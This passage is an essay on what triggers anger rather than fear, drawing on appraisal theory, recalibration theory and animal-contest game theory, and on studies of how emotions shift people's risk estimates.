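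A boundary violation can be defined as treating a creature, or something it regards as its own, in a way it doesn't accept from the individual doing it. Boundaries depend on who is crossing them, so a dog may let its owner take its bone but bite another dog that tries.

### Offence and frustration

Lazarus gave each emotion a *core relational theme*, a short statement of what the situation means for the person in it. His theme for anger is "a demeaning offense against me and mine". He thought four appraisals were necessary and together sufficient for anger: the event matters to your goals, it goes against them, it bears on your self-esteem or your standing with others, and someone is to blame because they could have controlled what they did. Believing that you could attack successfully makes anger more likely, but Lazarus didn't require it, so the chance of winning matters less in his theory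 than in the simple claim.

This is close to the idea of a boundary violation, and "mine" extends it to family and property. The word "demeaning" is a problem because it fits an insult better than a borrowed chainsaw, and it is hard to apply to a dog or a baby, which probably don't have much self-esteem to protect.

A simpler theory does not require an offence. In 1939 John Dollard, Neal Miller and three colleagues at Yale proposed that aggression always presupposes frustration, meaning interference with something the creature is trying to do, and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. They soon regretted the second claim. In *The Frustration-Aggression Hypothesis*, Miller, Sears and colleagues (1941) explained that frustration prompts several kinds of response, and an urge to aggression is only one of them. If a vending machine keeps your money, you may press the button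 again, then try the coin return, and hit the machine only after both have failed. They also suggested testing whether someone is holding back an urge to aggression by adding a second frustration, too slight to cause aggression by itself, and seeing whether the person lashes out.

The Yale group were explaining aggression, not anger, but later psychologists applied the idea to both. Leonard Berkowitz revised it in *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989). He argued that frustrations can incline people to aggression even when they are neither arbitrary nor aimed at anyone, and that the more unpleasant the frustration, the stronger the inclination. If unpleasantness produces this inclination, other unpleasant things should have the same effect. Macmillan's *Anger*, a textbook chapter, lists bad smells, heat, traffic jams and aches among the annoyances that can make us angry even though they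 are no one's fault.

### The welfare trade-off ratio

The recalibration theory, which Aaron Sell developed with Tooby, Cosmides and others, returns to the offender and makes the offence more precise. It holds that anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, and that the usual trigger is a sign that somebody puts too little weight on your interests. The theory represents that weight by a number called the *welfare trade-off ratio*, or *w*. If someone can gain a benefit *b* by an action that would cost you *c*, he will take it only if

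*b* > *w* × *c*

With a *w* of 1, he values your welfare as much as his own. With a *w* of 0.5, he will let you lose up to twice what he gains. With a *w* of zero, your losses don't matter to him, and with a negative *w*, he would take a loss himself to hurt you.

Suppose a man gains 2 by doing something that makes you lose 10, and let *w* be the weight he gives your welfare relative to his own. His choice implies that 2 is greater than 10*w*, so his *w* is below 0.2. If you expected 0.5, perhaps because he is a friend, the theory predicts that you will be angry, because someone with a *w* of 0.5 would have done it only for a gain of more than 5. If he had gained 8 instead, you would have lost just as much, but you could conclude only that his *w* is below 0.8, which is compatible with the 0.5 you expected. The larger benefit excuses him because it removes the evidence of disregard, though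 he may still care nothing for you.

The Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *The design and evolved function of anger* gives the example of a friend who ruins your silk scarf. You would probably feel little or no anger if she used it as a tourniquet to stop her child bleeding to death, but you probably would be angry if she wiped ketchup off her face with it because she couldn't be bothered to reach for a napkin. You can also be angry without suffering a cost. You may resent a favour when you realise that somebody did it only to save himself trouble.

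Your expectations of someone depend on your relationship, including whether you are relatives or friends and how much bargaining power you have. They can also depend on the stakes. Sell and his co-workers mention that a person might give a friend's interests the same weight as his own when deciding who gets a parking space, but not a promotion, so *w* need not be a single number for each pair of people.

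To test the theory, Sell and colleagues ran 23 experiments in six cultures. In one story, a classmate pushes in front of you at a payphone and you miss your bus. You then learn that the call saved a lottery ticket, worth either $1,000 or $5 in the American version. In all five countries where the team used this story, people were angrier when the ticket was worth less. The difference ranged from 0.39 standard deviations in Romania to about 1.2 in the United States. If anger responded to unequal outcomes, the larger prize should have made people angrier, because it widens the gap between you and the classmate. If anger responded only to blocked goals, the prize should have made no difference, because you miss the same bus either way.

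In another story, a student on a class trip puts a slug and a rude message in your lunch. People were angrier if he knew whose lunch it was than if he had picked one at random. Righi and Silva Júnior (2025), in *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, repeated both experiments with 225 people in Brazil and found differences in the same directions. The differences were 0.55 and 1.37 standard deviations.

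The results among the Shuar were less consistent. Women were much less angry if the visitor had used the pot to brew a drink for the president of the Shuar Federation than for her husband. Men were about equally angry whether the visitor had used the chainsaw to get firewood or to free the truck that was taking his group home. The researchers suggest they had underestimated the value of firewood to people who cook on wood fires. They may be right, but their explanation shows how easily one can save the theory by revising *b* afterwards. The experiments test whether anger rises or falls when a cost or benefit changes, but they don't measure anyone's *w* or the *w* that anyone expected.

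The Brazilian figures also suggest that people care about the intrusion itself as well as the disregard it reveals. On a scale from −3 for "much less angry" to +3 for "much angrier", learning about the large prize changed people's anger by only −0.86 on average, although the prize was worth far more than an hour's wait for a bus. Learning that the prankster had chosen a lunch at random hardly changed their anger (−0.09), although they had started out very angry. The recalibration theorists can reply that someone who plays such a prank takes a risk with everybody's lunch, including yours, and so shows some disregard for you. The simpler explanation is that he has still put a cockroach in your food, as he did in the Brazilian version, and the caller has still pushed in without asking.

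All of these people were predicting how angry they would be in an imagined situation, so the usual objection to self-reports applies here too. Most of the samples outside the Amazon were also students.

### Accidents and apologies

A man treads on your foot and apologises. He has literally crossed a boundary, but most of us soon calm down. The blocked-goal theory has trouble explaining this, because the apology does nothing for your foot. Lazarus can say that the man isn't to blame. On the recalibration theory, an act is good evidence of a low *w* only if the person knew how much harm it would do, whom it would hurt and what he would gain, and this man knew none of those things. His apology signals that he will take more care not to hurt you in future, which may be why apologies work even when the offender offers no compensation.

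Accidents are not always innocent. We take more precautions around people we value, so a driver who hits you while texting has shown how little he was thinking about you or anyone else on the road.

The Penn State textbook *Anger* uses a 1962 experiment on excuses by Burnstein and Worchel to argue that not every frustration causes anger. An accomplice of the experimenters kept disrupting a group that was trying to solve a problem. In one condition he blamed a hearing defect, and in another he had no good reason, but he blocked the group's goal either way.

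Berkowitz and Eddie Harmon-Jones argued that physical discomfort, or merely making the muscle movements typical of anger, can produce anger without the expected appraisals. *Appraisal as a Pervasive Determinant of Anger* (Smith and Kirby, 2004) defends appraisal theory against this argument. Berkowitz better explains the first second or so, when your foot hurts and you are angry before you know who did it. But the two sides may be describing different stages. Pain could start a brief anger, and your judgement of the other person would then determine whether it lasts. The simple claim depends on whether you take the event as an intrusion, and you can see an intrusion where there is none or miss a real one.

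### Anger on a stranger's behalf

If you see a man kick over a beggar's cup, you may be angry even if the beggar is a stranger to you. Lazarus's "me and mine" has to be read very broadly to include the beggar. The blocked-goal theory can explain your anger only by assuming you have the goal that people should treat beggars decently, and one can invent such a goal for any case. The recalibration theory clearly explains why the beggar would be angry, but it explains your anger less clearly, because the man has shown no particular disregard for you.

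Evidence that Sell and colleagues cite suggests that bystanders and victims react differently when an offender chooses a victim at random. Bystanders think such offenders deserve more punishment, and courts are more likely to convict them, but victims are less angry, as in the story of the slug. Sell and colleagues use this contrast to argue that anger didn't originate to enforce social norms. By the same reasoning, a bystander's anger isn't just the victim's calculation made on someone else's behalf. The evidence is indirect, though, because wanting punishment isn't the same as being angry, and a criminal who attacks at random is also a danger to the bystander.

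*Contractualist Moral Cognition* places the recalibration theory among accounts that base moral judgement on something like an agreement, which suggests a way to extend it. The bystander might compare what the man did with what anyone in the beggar's place could insist on. People can treat someone else's boundary as their own concern. This extension is reasonable but goes beyond the simple claim, and Hobbes sensibly gave it a separate name, indignation.

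### Printers and babies

People describe themselves as angry when a printer jams before a deadline, even though a printer can't slight them. The blocked-goal theory easily explains this. *A case study of College English teachers' emotional experiences* includes three teachers who were angry when technical failures disrupted their classes. *The effects of subjective loss of control on risk-taking behavior* gives computer trouble as an everyday example of a loss of control that hampers your work without threatening you personally.

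The other theories can say that we treat the machine as a person. Averill found that nearly all anger was directed at people, and that in the few exceptions the angry person treated the target "as if it were a person". *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction* notes that adults blame the rain for spoiling their plans and accuse walls of hurting them, and explains this as treating a thing as an interaction partner. Roseman says something similar about anger at oneself, as when you demand to know why you left your briefcase in the middle of the floor.

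If only agents can violate boundaries, shouting at a printer is a misfire of anger, like panic in an empty room. That is plausible for the shouting, but less plausible for the bad temper that comes with heat or a headache, which may have no target. In Roseman's scheme, the response to an obstacle that no person caused is *frustration*, which aims to overcome the obstacle, whereas anger aims to change what somebody does. If a broken printer counted as violating your right to a working one, every blocked goal would be a boundary violation, and the term would add nothing to "blocked goal".

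Babies are a harder case, because they probably have no theory about who is to blame. Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990), in *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, studied eighty babies aged two, four, six and eight months. For 48 babies, pulling with an arm turned on a display of pictures and sound. The other 32 had no control over the display. When the researchers disconnected the arm from the display, the babies who had been in control made more angry faces, and tended to do so while pulling. Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis, in *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy*, report that these babies had pulled more and more often while it worked, so they had evidently learned that pulling turned on the display.

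It's debatable whether this was anger. *Anger as a Basic Emotion and Its Role in Personality Building* argues that proper anger appears only towards the end of the first year, when a child can perceive that something is blocking what she meant to do, and that earlier reactions are general distress. Sullivan and colleagues accept that a baby's negative expressions don't match situations very closely. But they report that babies under six months reliably make angry faces and try harder when they lose access to something they want, and that their interest returns when they get it back. The extra effort is better evidence of anger than the face, because general distress wouldn't explain why a baby pulls at the thing that used to work.

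The babies had lost control of something that had been theirs to control, but a boundary violation also needs an intruder, and there was none, or at least none they could detect. Sullivan and colleagues think that judgements about other people's intentions become important by about nine months. Anger at violations may therefore develop from an earlier response to lost control, as babies learn that other people can cause the loss. If so, the blocked-goal theory describes how anger begins, and the recalibration theory describes much of how adults use it.

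### Fear without a violation

Someone who freezes on a high ledge is afraid, though nobody has violated a boundary. People are also afraid of illness, storms, the dark and exams. None of the three theories of anger was meant to explain these fears. Lazarus's theme for fright is an immediate and overwhelming physical danger, which doesn't require an offender. Macmillan's *Emotional Development* reports that a loud noise or a sudden loss of support can frighten a newborn, months before the child is likely to judge anyone's intentions.

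Fear has many triggers besides violation, and the simple claim can explain only the fear that follows when another creature intrudes. If a drop counts as a violation because your body is a boundary and the drop threatens it, then so does any other danger of harm, and the word again becomes too broad to be useful. The second half of the simple claim also doesn't apply, because you aren't in a contest with a cliff that you could expect to win or lose.

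The claim fits theft, trespass, unwanted touching, insults and queue-jumping well. It fits accidents only while the victim thinks they were deliberate or careless, and it needs an extra assumption to explain anger on behalf of strangers. Even in the central cases, a violation doesn't guarantee anger. Roseman cites a study by Tong in which the probability of anger was 0.21 when people judged an event unfair, 0.33 when they also found it unpleasant, and 0.39 when they made both judgments and held someone else responsible. Roseman suspects that the study left out an important appraisal, which is whether the person thought anything could be done about the event.

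## How the chance of winning could decide between anger and fear

The simple claim leaves open how likely a creature must be to win before it becomes angry instead of afraid. Biologists who study animal contests have an answer to the closely related question of when resisting is worth the risk.

### When it pays to resist

Suppose one dog has a bone and another comes to take it. Let *V* be the value of winning, *C* the cost of fighting and losing, which is mostly the cost of injuries, and *p* the owner's chance of winning a fight. If the owner gives up the bone, it gets 0. If it fights, it gets on average

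*pV* − (1 − *p*)*C*

Fighting pays when this is greater than 0, which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*V* + *C*)

If *V* is 10 and *C* is 30, the threshold is 30/40, or 0.75. A dog with a 0.8 chance of winning gains 2 on average by fighting, while a dog with a 0.6 chance loses 6. So even a dog that is likely to win can do better by walking away.

The threshold is lower when losing does less harm. If someone pushes in front of you in a queue and you object, he will probably do nothing worse than ignore you. With *V* at 10 and *C* at 1, objecting is worthwhile if your chance of winning is above about 0.09.

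The biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, measure an animal's gains and losses from a fight by their effect on its expected number of offspring. Natural selection can then favour animals that fight at roughly the right odds, whether or not they do any arithmetic.

### A cornered animal

So far, yielding has cost nothing. Now suppose the second dog has trapped the first in a corner and will maul it even if it gives up the bone. If yielding costs *L*, fighting pays when its average result is better than −*L*, which gives

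*p* > (*C* − *L*) / (*V* + *C*)

When *L* is 25, the threshold falls from 0.75 to 5/40, or 0.125. A dog with a 0.2 chance of winning would lose 22 on average by fighting and 25 by yielding, so it should attack.

In *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, the biologist Grafen (1987) explains why such poor odds can be good enough. Losing a fight matters only by how much worse it is than retreating, and for the trapped dog that difference is only 5. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. His main example is a species in which only animals with a territory can breed, territories last a long time and vacant ones are rare. An animal that always gave way to owners would probably never breed, so even dying in a fight would barely reduce the number of offspring it could expect.

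LibreTexts' *Fight or Flight* matches fighting with anger and fleeing with fear. The trapped dog is a counterexample, because it attacks even though it expects to lose. If you open a gate behind it, *L* drops to 0, the threshold goes back up to 0.75, and the dog should run. A dog with a 0.8 chance of winning should fight whether the gate is open or shut. Both dogs attack while the gate is shut, so you might not be able to tell which one is afraid until you open it. Unclipping the lead of Wood and Coan's snarling dog is a good test for the same reason.

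The simple claim therefore has to be about the chance of winning, not about whether fighting is worthwhile. It then correctly implies that the trapped dog is afraid, but it is wrong about the queue. If you think there is only a 0.2 chance that the man will move, you expect to lose, yet you are probably angry and not at all afraid of him. The thief who runs too fast to catch is a similar case. Neither man is dangerous, which suggests that fear depends on how much harm you expect, and so on *C* and *L* as well as *p*. A poor chance of winning may make anger less useful without making you afraid.

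### Fighting ability and why it pays to assess it

An animal's chance of winning depends on its fighting ability compared with its opponent's. Biologists call this ability resource-holding potential. It includes size, weapons and temporary advantages such as a better position.

The stronger animal will not necessarily win a long contest. Parker (2019), in *So we all choose our own assessment rules?*, recalls an "assessor rule" he proposed in 1974. Under this rule, the value of the prize to each contestant is divided by the rate at which that contestant incurs losses in the contest, and the one with the lower result should withdraw. Suppose a strong dog values a bone at 10 and loses 2 a minute, while a weak dog values it at 30 and loses 10 a minute. The strong dog can hold out for five minutes before its losses exceed the value of the bone, and the weak dog for only three, so the weak dog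 should withdraw. If the weak dog were starving and valued the bone at 60, it could hold out for six minutes, and the strong dog should withdraw.

Assessing an opponent takes effort, and an animal could instead always fight or always yield. Maynard Smith and Parker compare these policies in a game now known as Hawk–Dove. A Hawk fights until its opponent retreats or one of them gets hurt. A Dove displays, but retreats if its opponent attacks. Two Doves settle the matter by display, and each has an equal chance of winning. With *V* at 10 and *C* at 30, an animal's average payoffs are:

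| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −10 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

Neither policy can take over. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 10 from each contest, while the Doves get 5 from each other. A lone Dove among Hawks gets 0, which is better than the −10 that Hawks get from each other. The population settles when animals fight with probability *V*/*C*, or one third, which gives them about 3.3 per contest. This is an *evolutionarily stable strategy*, which means that when everyone follows it, no rare alternative can do better.

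Now suppose that the larger animal wins 90 per cent of fights and that each animal is the larger one in half its contests. The University of Helsinki's *Asymmetric games (bimatrix games)* defines an Assessor as an animal that plays Hawk when it is stronger and Dove when it is weaker. In the mixed population, a lone Assessor would get an average of 6 per contest, while the others would get 3.3. If every animal were an Assessor, there would be no fights and each would average 5. In this population, a lone Hawk would get 10 from each smaller opponent but lose an average of 26 to each larger one, averaging −8 overall. A lone Dove would average 2.5.

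Assessment can also do an animal more harm than good. Geritz (2016) asks in a set of exercises whether animals should still assess opponents if doing so lowers their payoff. In a model by Dubois (2024), in *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks*, while one animal assesses its opponent, the opponent may start eating the food. In the example above, a Dove that didn't assess would do just as well as the Assessors once assessment lowered their payoff by 2.5 per contest.

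These results are the best reason in contest theory for expecting something like the simple claim to be true. A creature that attacked every intruder would be a Hawk, one that always gave way would be a Dove, and one that responded to relative strength would do better than either. But the models only show that conditional behaviour is an advantage. A single mechanism that switched between attacking and giving way would do just as well as two separate emotions.

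### Winning without a fight

The threshold of 0.75 applies only if the opponent is certain to fight. Suppose the larger dog would win only 60 per cent of fights, and so would lose 6 on average by fighting. If the smaller dog backs down with probability *r*, the larger dog gains 10*r* − 6(1 − *r*) on average by standing firm, which is positive when *r* is above 0.375. A dog can therefore have a good chance of keeping its bone even if it would lose on average by fighting. A threatening display is useful because it can make the opponent more likely to back down.

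With these numbers, the opposite convention would be stable too. If small dogs always stood firm and large ones always gave way, a large dog that broke the convention would have to fight with a 0.6 chance of winning, which is too low to make fighting worthwhile. Maynard Smith and Parker call this outcome paradoxical and think it is unlikely in nature, partly because the usual convention can evolve from a wider range of starting points.

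Animals can also settle disputes by who got there first. Maynard Smith and Parker describe an experiment in which Kummer left a male hamadryas baboon with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while another male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, that male avoided a conflict. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles, using a different female, and again the male who had arrived first kept her. A difference in fighting ability can't explain both results. An owner may thus expect to win because it is the owner, which connects the chance of winning to the boundary itself.

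The convention fails when both sides have reason to think they are the owner. Gilbert let two male swallowtail butterflies occupy the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in the dark in between. An intruding male normally leaves quickly, but when Gilbert released both on the same day after two weeks, they had a long, damaging fight. If butterflies had emotions, the simple claim would predict that both were angry.

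Sometimes an animal can find out whether it is stronger than its opponent only by starting to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker model this as a butting match between two rams for a prize worth 10. Losing the first round subtracts 1 from a ram's payoff, and each later loss subtracts twice as much as the one before. If the stronger ram always wins a round, a ram that loses the first should leave. If the stronger ram wins only 70 to 80 per cent of rounds, one loss is weaker evidence, and a ram should carry on until it loses the third round. If the chance of winning decides between anger and fear, a creature in such a match might begin angry and become afraid even though its opponent had done nothing new.

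An animal might also give up without estimating its chances. Briffa and Elwood (2008) point out that models of contests make different assumptions about what information the opponents use. An animal that stopped at a certain level of its own exhaustion would usually give up sooner when it was weak, so it could look as if it had compared itself with its opponent. The simple claim requires an estimate, even if the estimate is unconscious.

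### Coping potential

Psychologists who study appraisal have a similar idea that applies beyond fights. Smith and Lazarus (1990), in *Emotion and Adaptation*, divide coping potential into two kinds. Problem-focused coping potential is how far you think you can act on the situation to get what you want. Emotion-focused coping potential is how well you think you could adjust to the situation psychologically. If a neighbour builds a fence across your garden, the first is how likely you think you are to get the fence moved, and the second is how well you think you could learn to live with a smaller garden.

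The perceived chance of winning is close to problem-focused coping potential, but Smith and Lazarus don't use that to separate anger from fear. As in Lazarus's own theory, you can be angry about the fence without high coping potential, as long as you blame the neighbour. They discuss anxiety rather than fear, and associate it with low or uncertain coping potential, especially emotion-focused coping potential, because a danger is worse if you doubt that you could bear the result. Low problem-focused coping potential leads to sadness if you also have no hope that things will improve. So under their scheme, you should be sad rather than afraid if a court rules that the fence can stay for ever.

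They also distinguish anxiety from retreat. An anxious person wants to avoid the threat, but may do so by fleeing, by staying and keeping watch, or by attacking first. The trapped dog fits this description well.

Klaus Scherer's predictions are closer to the simple claim. In a table reproduced in a Penn State textbook, he predicts that the sense of power is very low in fear, medium in cold anger and high in rage. But he also predicts that it is very low in sadness, so a lack of power doesn't identify fear in his scheme either.

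Studies have had mixed results on whether a sense of power contributes to anger. Roseman suggests this is because control matters at two times. An angry person had too little control to prevent the offence but may have enough to do something about it now. Someone who has just lost his bag could honestly tell a researcher that he had no control over the situation and still expect to get the bag back.

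### Does anger depend on what anger would achieve?

Coping potential is about what you can do. The philosopher Paul Griffiths proposes that appraisal also takes account of what the emotion itself is likely to achieve. He calls this the Machiavellian emotion hypothesis in *Towards a 'Machiavellian' Theory of Emotional Appraisal*. If a colleague takes credit for your work, for example, you might become angry partly because anger would get you an apology. Griffiths thinks Lazarus's account of anger already contains some of this idea, because it includes whether aggression is a workable way to cope.

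Griffiths cites a study in which Nancy Stein and colleagues asked people about the causes of their emotions. One important factor in whether a loss led to anger or sadness was whether the person could get restitution or compensation. This finding makes more sense if anger is a way of getting something back than if it is only a response to being wronged, because a theft is just as wrong when the thief has already spent the money.

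People are known to show anger selectively. Griffiths suggests that they also become angry selectively, and he uses rhesus monkeys as an example. When a dominant monkey searches a subordinate's cheek pouches for food, the subordinate never displays anger. It could be hiding its anger, but Griffiths thinks it is simpler to suppose that it isn't angry. This argument is weak, since people often hide their anger from those who could punish them. It would be better to look for other parts of the response package, for example by checking whether the subordinate is more aggressive towards the dominant monkey later, when an ally is nearby.

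The hypothesis doesn't require cunning. Griffiths and Scarantino, in *Emotions in the wild*, point out that male golden Sebright chickens make a fuss over a good piece of food only when females are around. A very simple mechanism could produce that difference. Human appraisal can also be fast. A footballer turns angrily on an opponent who grabs his shirt and makes him lose the ball, and Griffiths doubts that the footballer first forms a belief that someone has wronged him and then separately decides what to do.

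The main danger is that we can imagine a payoff for almost any outburst. You may be furious with a thief you will never see again, and someone could say that your anger warns other thieves or wins you sympathy. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to change what anger could achieve while keeping the offence the same, and predict the result beforehand.

### Bargaining power

Most human anger has little to do with fighting. A parent who is angry about a child's untidy bedroom doesn't need to know who would win a fight. The simple claim covers such anger only if "winning" means getting the other person to give way by any means.

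The recalibration theory uses a broader notion, *bargaining power*. According to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology, it comes from being able to harm others and from being able to give or withhold benefits. Someone with a lot of it should expect others to give her welfare more weight, and should become angry more easily when they don't. Suppose a manager cancels the holiday of the only employee who understands the payroll system. Even if the manager is twice the employee's size, the employee can refuse to work overtime at the end of the month, and so has good reason to expect to win.

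Sulking is a clear example of anger that works by withholding benefits. Griffiths and Scarantino describe it as refusing mutually beneficial cooperation until the other person makes concessions, and compare it to a game of chicken. That game has the same structure as Hawk–Dove, because each side does best if it holds out while the other gives in, and both do badly if neither gives in. The threshold therefore applies here too, with *V* as the better treatment that the sulker wants and *C* as what she loses if the other person lets the friendship lapse. Someone with few other friends has more to lose, so she should need better odds before she starts to sulk.

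Roseman adds that being in the right can be a source of power. It may help you influence the offender directly or get support from other people. A child can be angry with an adult who cheats at cards if she expects the other adults to take her side.

This broader meaning makes the simple claim more plausible but also easier to protect from counterexamples. If a powerless person gets angry, one can always say that she had some bargaining power, or thought she did. To test the claim, researchers need to measure people's strength, their allies and how much others depend on them before seeing who gets angry.

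### Freezing, submission, sadness and bluff

The threshold assumes that a creature must either resist or yield. Suppose you wake and hear a burglar downstairs who doesn't know you are home. You may lie still, which is neither resisting him nor giving him anything. Like running away, this is a typical fear response and could keep you safe. But it makes sense only if he is unlikely to find you, and the formula doesn't include the chance of being found.

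An animal that lives in a group has to consider future contests, because it will meet the winner again. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk–Dove Game* (2019) models repeated contests over resources. In its simulations, sharing was stable only when fighting did little harm and the two animals had similar fighting ability. Real animals often fight at first, after which the loser submits. It can submit without running away, by staying close to the winner and letting it eat first. Appeasement goes further than submission by reducing the harm the loser suffers from yielding. If your boss is shouting at you, an apology may stop him, whereas silence would let him continue.

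Submission may come from shame rather than fear. Griffiths suggests that shame is partly a strategy of accepting another person's dominance, and mentions the anthropologist Daniel Fessler's proposal that shame grew out of an older response to having low status. Roseman also lists hiding and submitting as typical of shame. So a person who expects to lose a dispute about her standing may feel ashamed without expecting anyone to hurt her.

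A person who is certain to lose may have nothing to fear if there is nothing left to win. Young children who are separated from a caregiver usually protest at first, sometimes with tantrums, and later become despondent. Roseman attributes the change to the child's fading sense that she can bring the caregiver back. Her chance of success has dropped, which on the simple claim should turn her anger into fear, but it turns into despair instead. Smith and Lazarus think sadness helps people get support and give up lost commitments, neither of which is a way of escaping danger.

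Bluffing makes it harder to infer a creature's expectations from its behaviour. Maynard Smith and Parker consider an animal with a mane that makes it look larger than it is. If opponents can't detect the trick, the mane will spread, particularly if animals with manes still judge fights by their real size and avoid those they would lose. Animals that can detect the bluff may end it, but in one version of the model they can spread only if *C* is less than twice *V*. With *V* at 10 and *C* at 30, the bluff would survive. A bluffing animal may therefore threaten an intruder but run as soon as it sees that the intruder won't back down. It expected to win the dispute but not a fight, and it is unclear which expectation the simple claim refers to.

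People can also be angry and afraid at the same time. A single estimate of your chance of winning can't explain this, because a chance close to the threshold would put you halfway between anger and fear, with no reason to feel much of either. Two separate estimates could explain it, one of how much harm the other person might do and one of how likely you are to make him back down. If the man with the knife is drunk and three of your friends are running towards you, both estimates are high, and you could well be both furious and terrified.

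## Evidence from people that control and strength separate anger from fear

If the chance of winning decides between anger and fear, people who remember being angry should remember thinking they could do something about the event, and people who remember being afraid should remember thinking they couldn't. Psychologists have been collecting such memories since the 1980s. Memories of anger do differ from memories of fear, but mostly in who caused the event and how fair it was.

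### What people remember about being angry or afraid

In 1985 the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall a time when they had felt a particular emotion. People then rated, among other things, how pleasant the situation was, how certain they were about what was happening, and who was responsible or in control. *From Appraisal to Emotion* (Ellsworth and Smith, 1988) summarises the results. Anger went with unpleasantness, effort, moderate certainty, and the belief that somebody else was responsible or in control. Fear stood out for great uncertainty and, to a lesser extent, for the belief that impersonal circumstances were in control.

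None of these ratings quite measures how likely people thought they were to win. People did rate how far they could influence events, but their answers about control and responsibility matched so closely that Smith and Ellsworth combined the two. If a thief took your car, you would score at the same end of the combined scale whether or not you expected to get it back, because you didn't cause the theft and couldn't have stopped it.

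Smith and Ellsworth next questioned students just before a midterm exam and again when they received their grades. Anger was still associated with unpleasantness and with holding somebody else responsible, but no longer with certainty or effort. Fear was associated with uncertainty less strongly than Smith and Ellsworth had predicted.

For the 1988 study they reversed the method. Each of 240 Stanford undergraduates recalled an unpleasant experience that fitted a description, such as a time when somebody else was in control. The description didn't mention any emotion. The students then rated how strongly they had felt various emotions, from 1 for "not at all" to 9 for "extremely". About 24 students received each description, and these were some of the averages:

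| What the students recalled | Anger | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Being in control | 4.39 | 4.75 |
| Somebody else being in control | 5.83 | 5.00 |
| Circumstances beyond anyone's control | 4.96 | 5.74 |
| Something unfair happening to them | 6.47 | 3.21 |
| Being certain about what was happening | 4.69 | 5.08 |
| Being uncertain about what was happening | 3.90 | 6.15 |

Students were angrier when somebody else had been in control than when they had been in control themselves, and about equally afraid in both cases. This looks like the opposite of what the simple claim implies, perhaps because an unpleasant event that you controlled was probably your own doing. One student who had wrecked a parent's car, for example, may have had nobody else to be angry with. Students who recalled their own control or responsibility felt much guiltier than those who recalled somebody else's.

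Fairness had a clearer effect. Students who recalled something unfair were the angriest, and their fear averaged 3.21, far below the 5.14 of those who recalled somebody's control or responsibility. Ellsworth and Smith connect this with Roseman's idea that being in the right gives you power, which would make you less likely to be afraid. The unfair events may also have been less dangerous, since something like an unfair grade can make you furious without hurting you the way a car crash can.

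Uncertainty raised average fear by about one point, but the groups were so small that this difference could easily have arisen by chance. Across all 240 students, those who were less certain did report somewhat more fear. Ellsworth and Smith suspect that the uncertainty that matters is about whether you can escape or deal with the threat, but their instructions asked only about certainty in general. If they are right, fear depends on something close to the perceived chance of winning, though doubting that you can cope isn't the same as expecting to lose.

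Only 15 of the students reported a single emotion, and the average was almost four. Angrier students were not reliably less afraid, as they should have been if one estimate of their chances shifted them between anger and fear. This isn't decisive, because the students rated a whole experience, and someone might be frightened during an argument and angry for the rest of the evening.

Memories of anger from other countries fit the same pattern. Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* describes a 1997 study in which Scherer asked people in six regions of the world to recall emotional experiences. The events that had made people angry stood out as unfair and externally caused.

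Psychologists have since done hundreds of similar studies. *Associations between cognitive appraisals and emotions* (2024) combined 2,634 results from 309 of them and found that 75 per cent of the links theorists had predicted were statistically significant, with an average correlation of 0.33 (0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one). People were angrier the more they held others responsible (0.37) and less angry the fairer they thought the situation was (−0.39). But they were slightly less angry the more control they thought they had (−0.12), and the link was stronger for how well they thought they could cope (−0.24). They were also angrier the more threatened they felt (0.37), as the simple claim would predict for fear.

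The figures for control and coping appear to contradict the simple claim, but the meta-analysis counts a student's confidence about passing a test as a belief about coping, and a confident student has less to be angry about. To learn whether control turns a grievance into anger, we would have to compare people who all have a grievance. Roseman cites two studies by Lemay and colleagues that come closer, because every participant recalled a time when they had been angry. Their anger was more intense when they thought they had more control. But nobody recalled fear, so the studies can't show what separates the two emotions.

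### Anger makes people more optimistic

The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed that anger and fear each incline people to see new situations in the way typical of that emotion, even when the situations are unrelated to what caused it. Angry people tend to think that events are certain and under human control, so Lerner and Keltner predicted that they would underrate risks and that frightened people would overrate them.

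The results in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) agreed with this. Fearful people made pessimistic estimates and avoided risky choices, while angry people made optimistic estimates and preferred risky choices. The pattern appeared both with emotions people already had and with emotions that Lerner and Keltner induced. Angry people's estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's, so the pessimism can't have come merely from being in an unpleasant state.

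Certainty and control both affected how strongly the emotions influenced people's judgements. Control was also a *mediator*, a step between a cause and its effect. Angry people felt more in control, and that feeling statistically accounted for at least some of their optimism.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and three colleagues repeated the test on a subject that Americans already had strong feelings about. In preliminary tests, they picked out some news clips that triggered fear and others that triggered anger (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Security Perception*). The survey took place in November 2001 and was the first to randomly assign a national sample to one emotion or the other, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. Respondents estimated the probability of eight risk-related events, according to Fischhoff,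 a decision scientist on the team.

The team published the main results in 2003 as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. Among 973 people aged 13 to 88, fear raised estimates of risk and made people plan more precautions, while anger did the reverse. Men were less pessimistic than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of that gap.

Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any set of memories. However, the frightening news clips may have told people more about danger than the angering ones did, which could have raised their estimates directly. Measuring the emotions people already had avoids that problem, but the estimates could then have caused the fear, since someone who thinks an attack is likely has a good reason to be afraid. Both methods gave the same result, which strengthens the evidence.

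The risk of a terrorist attack is also rather different from the chance of winning a dispute, because an American watching the news couldn't fight the attackers or yield to them. Fischhoff's comment on a later study is more relevant. He warned that people who let themselves get angry "may exaggerate the probability of success" of programmes against terrorism (quoted in Medical News Today, 2005).

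### Which comes first, anger or the sense of control?

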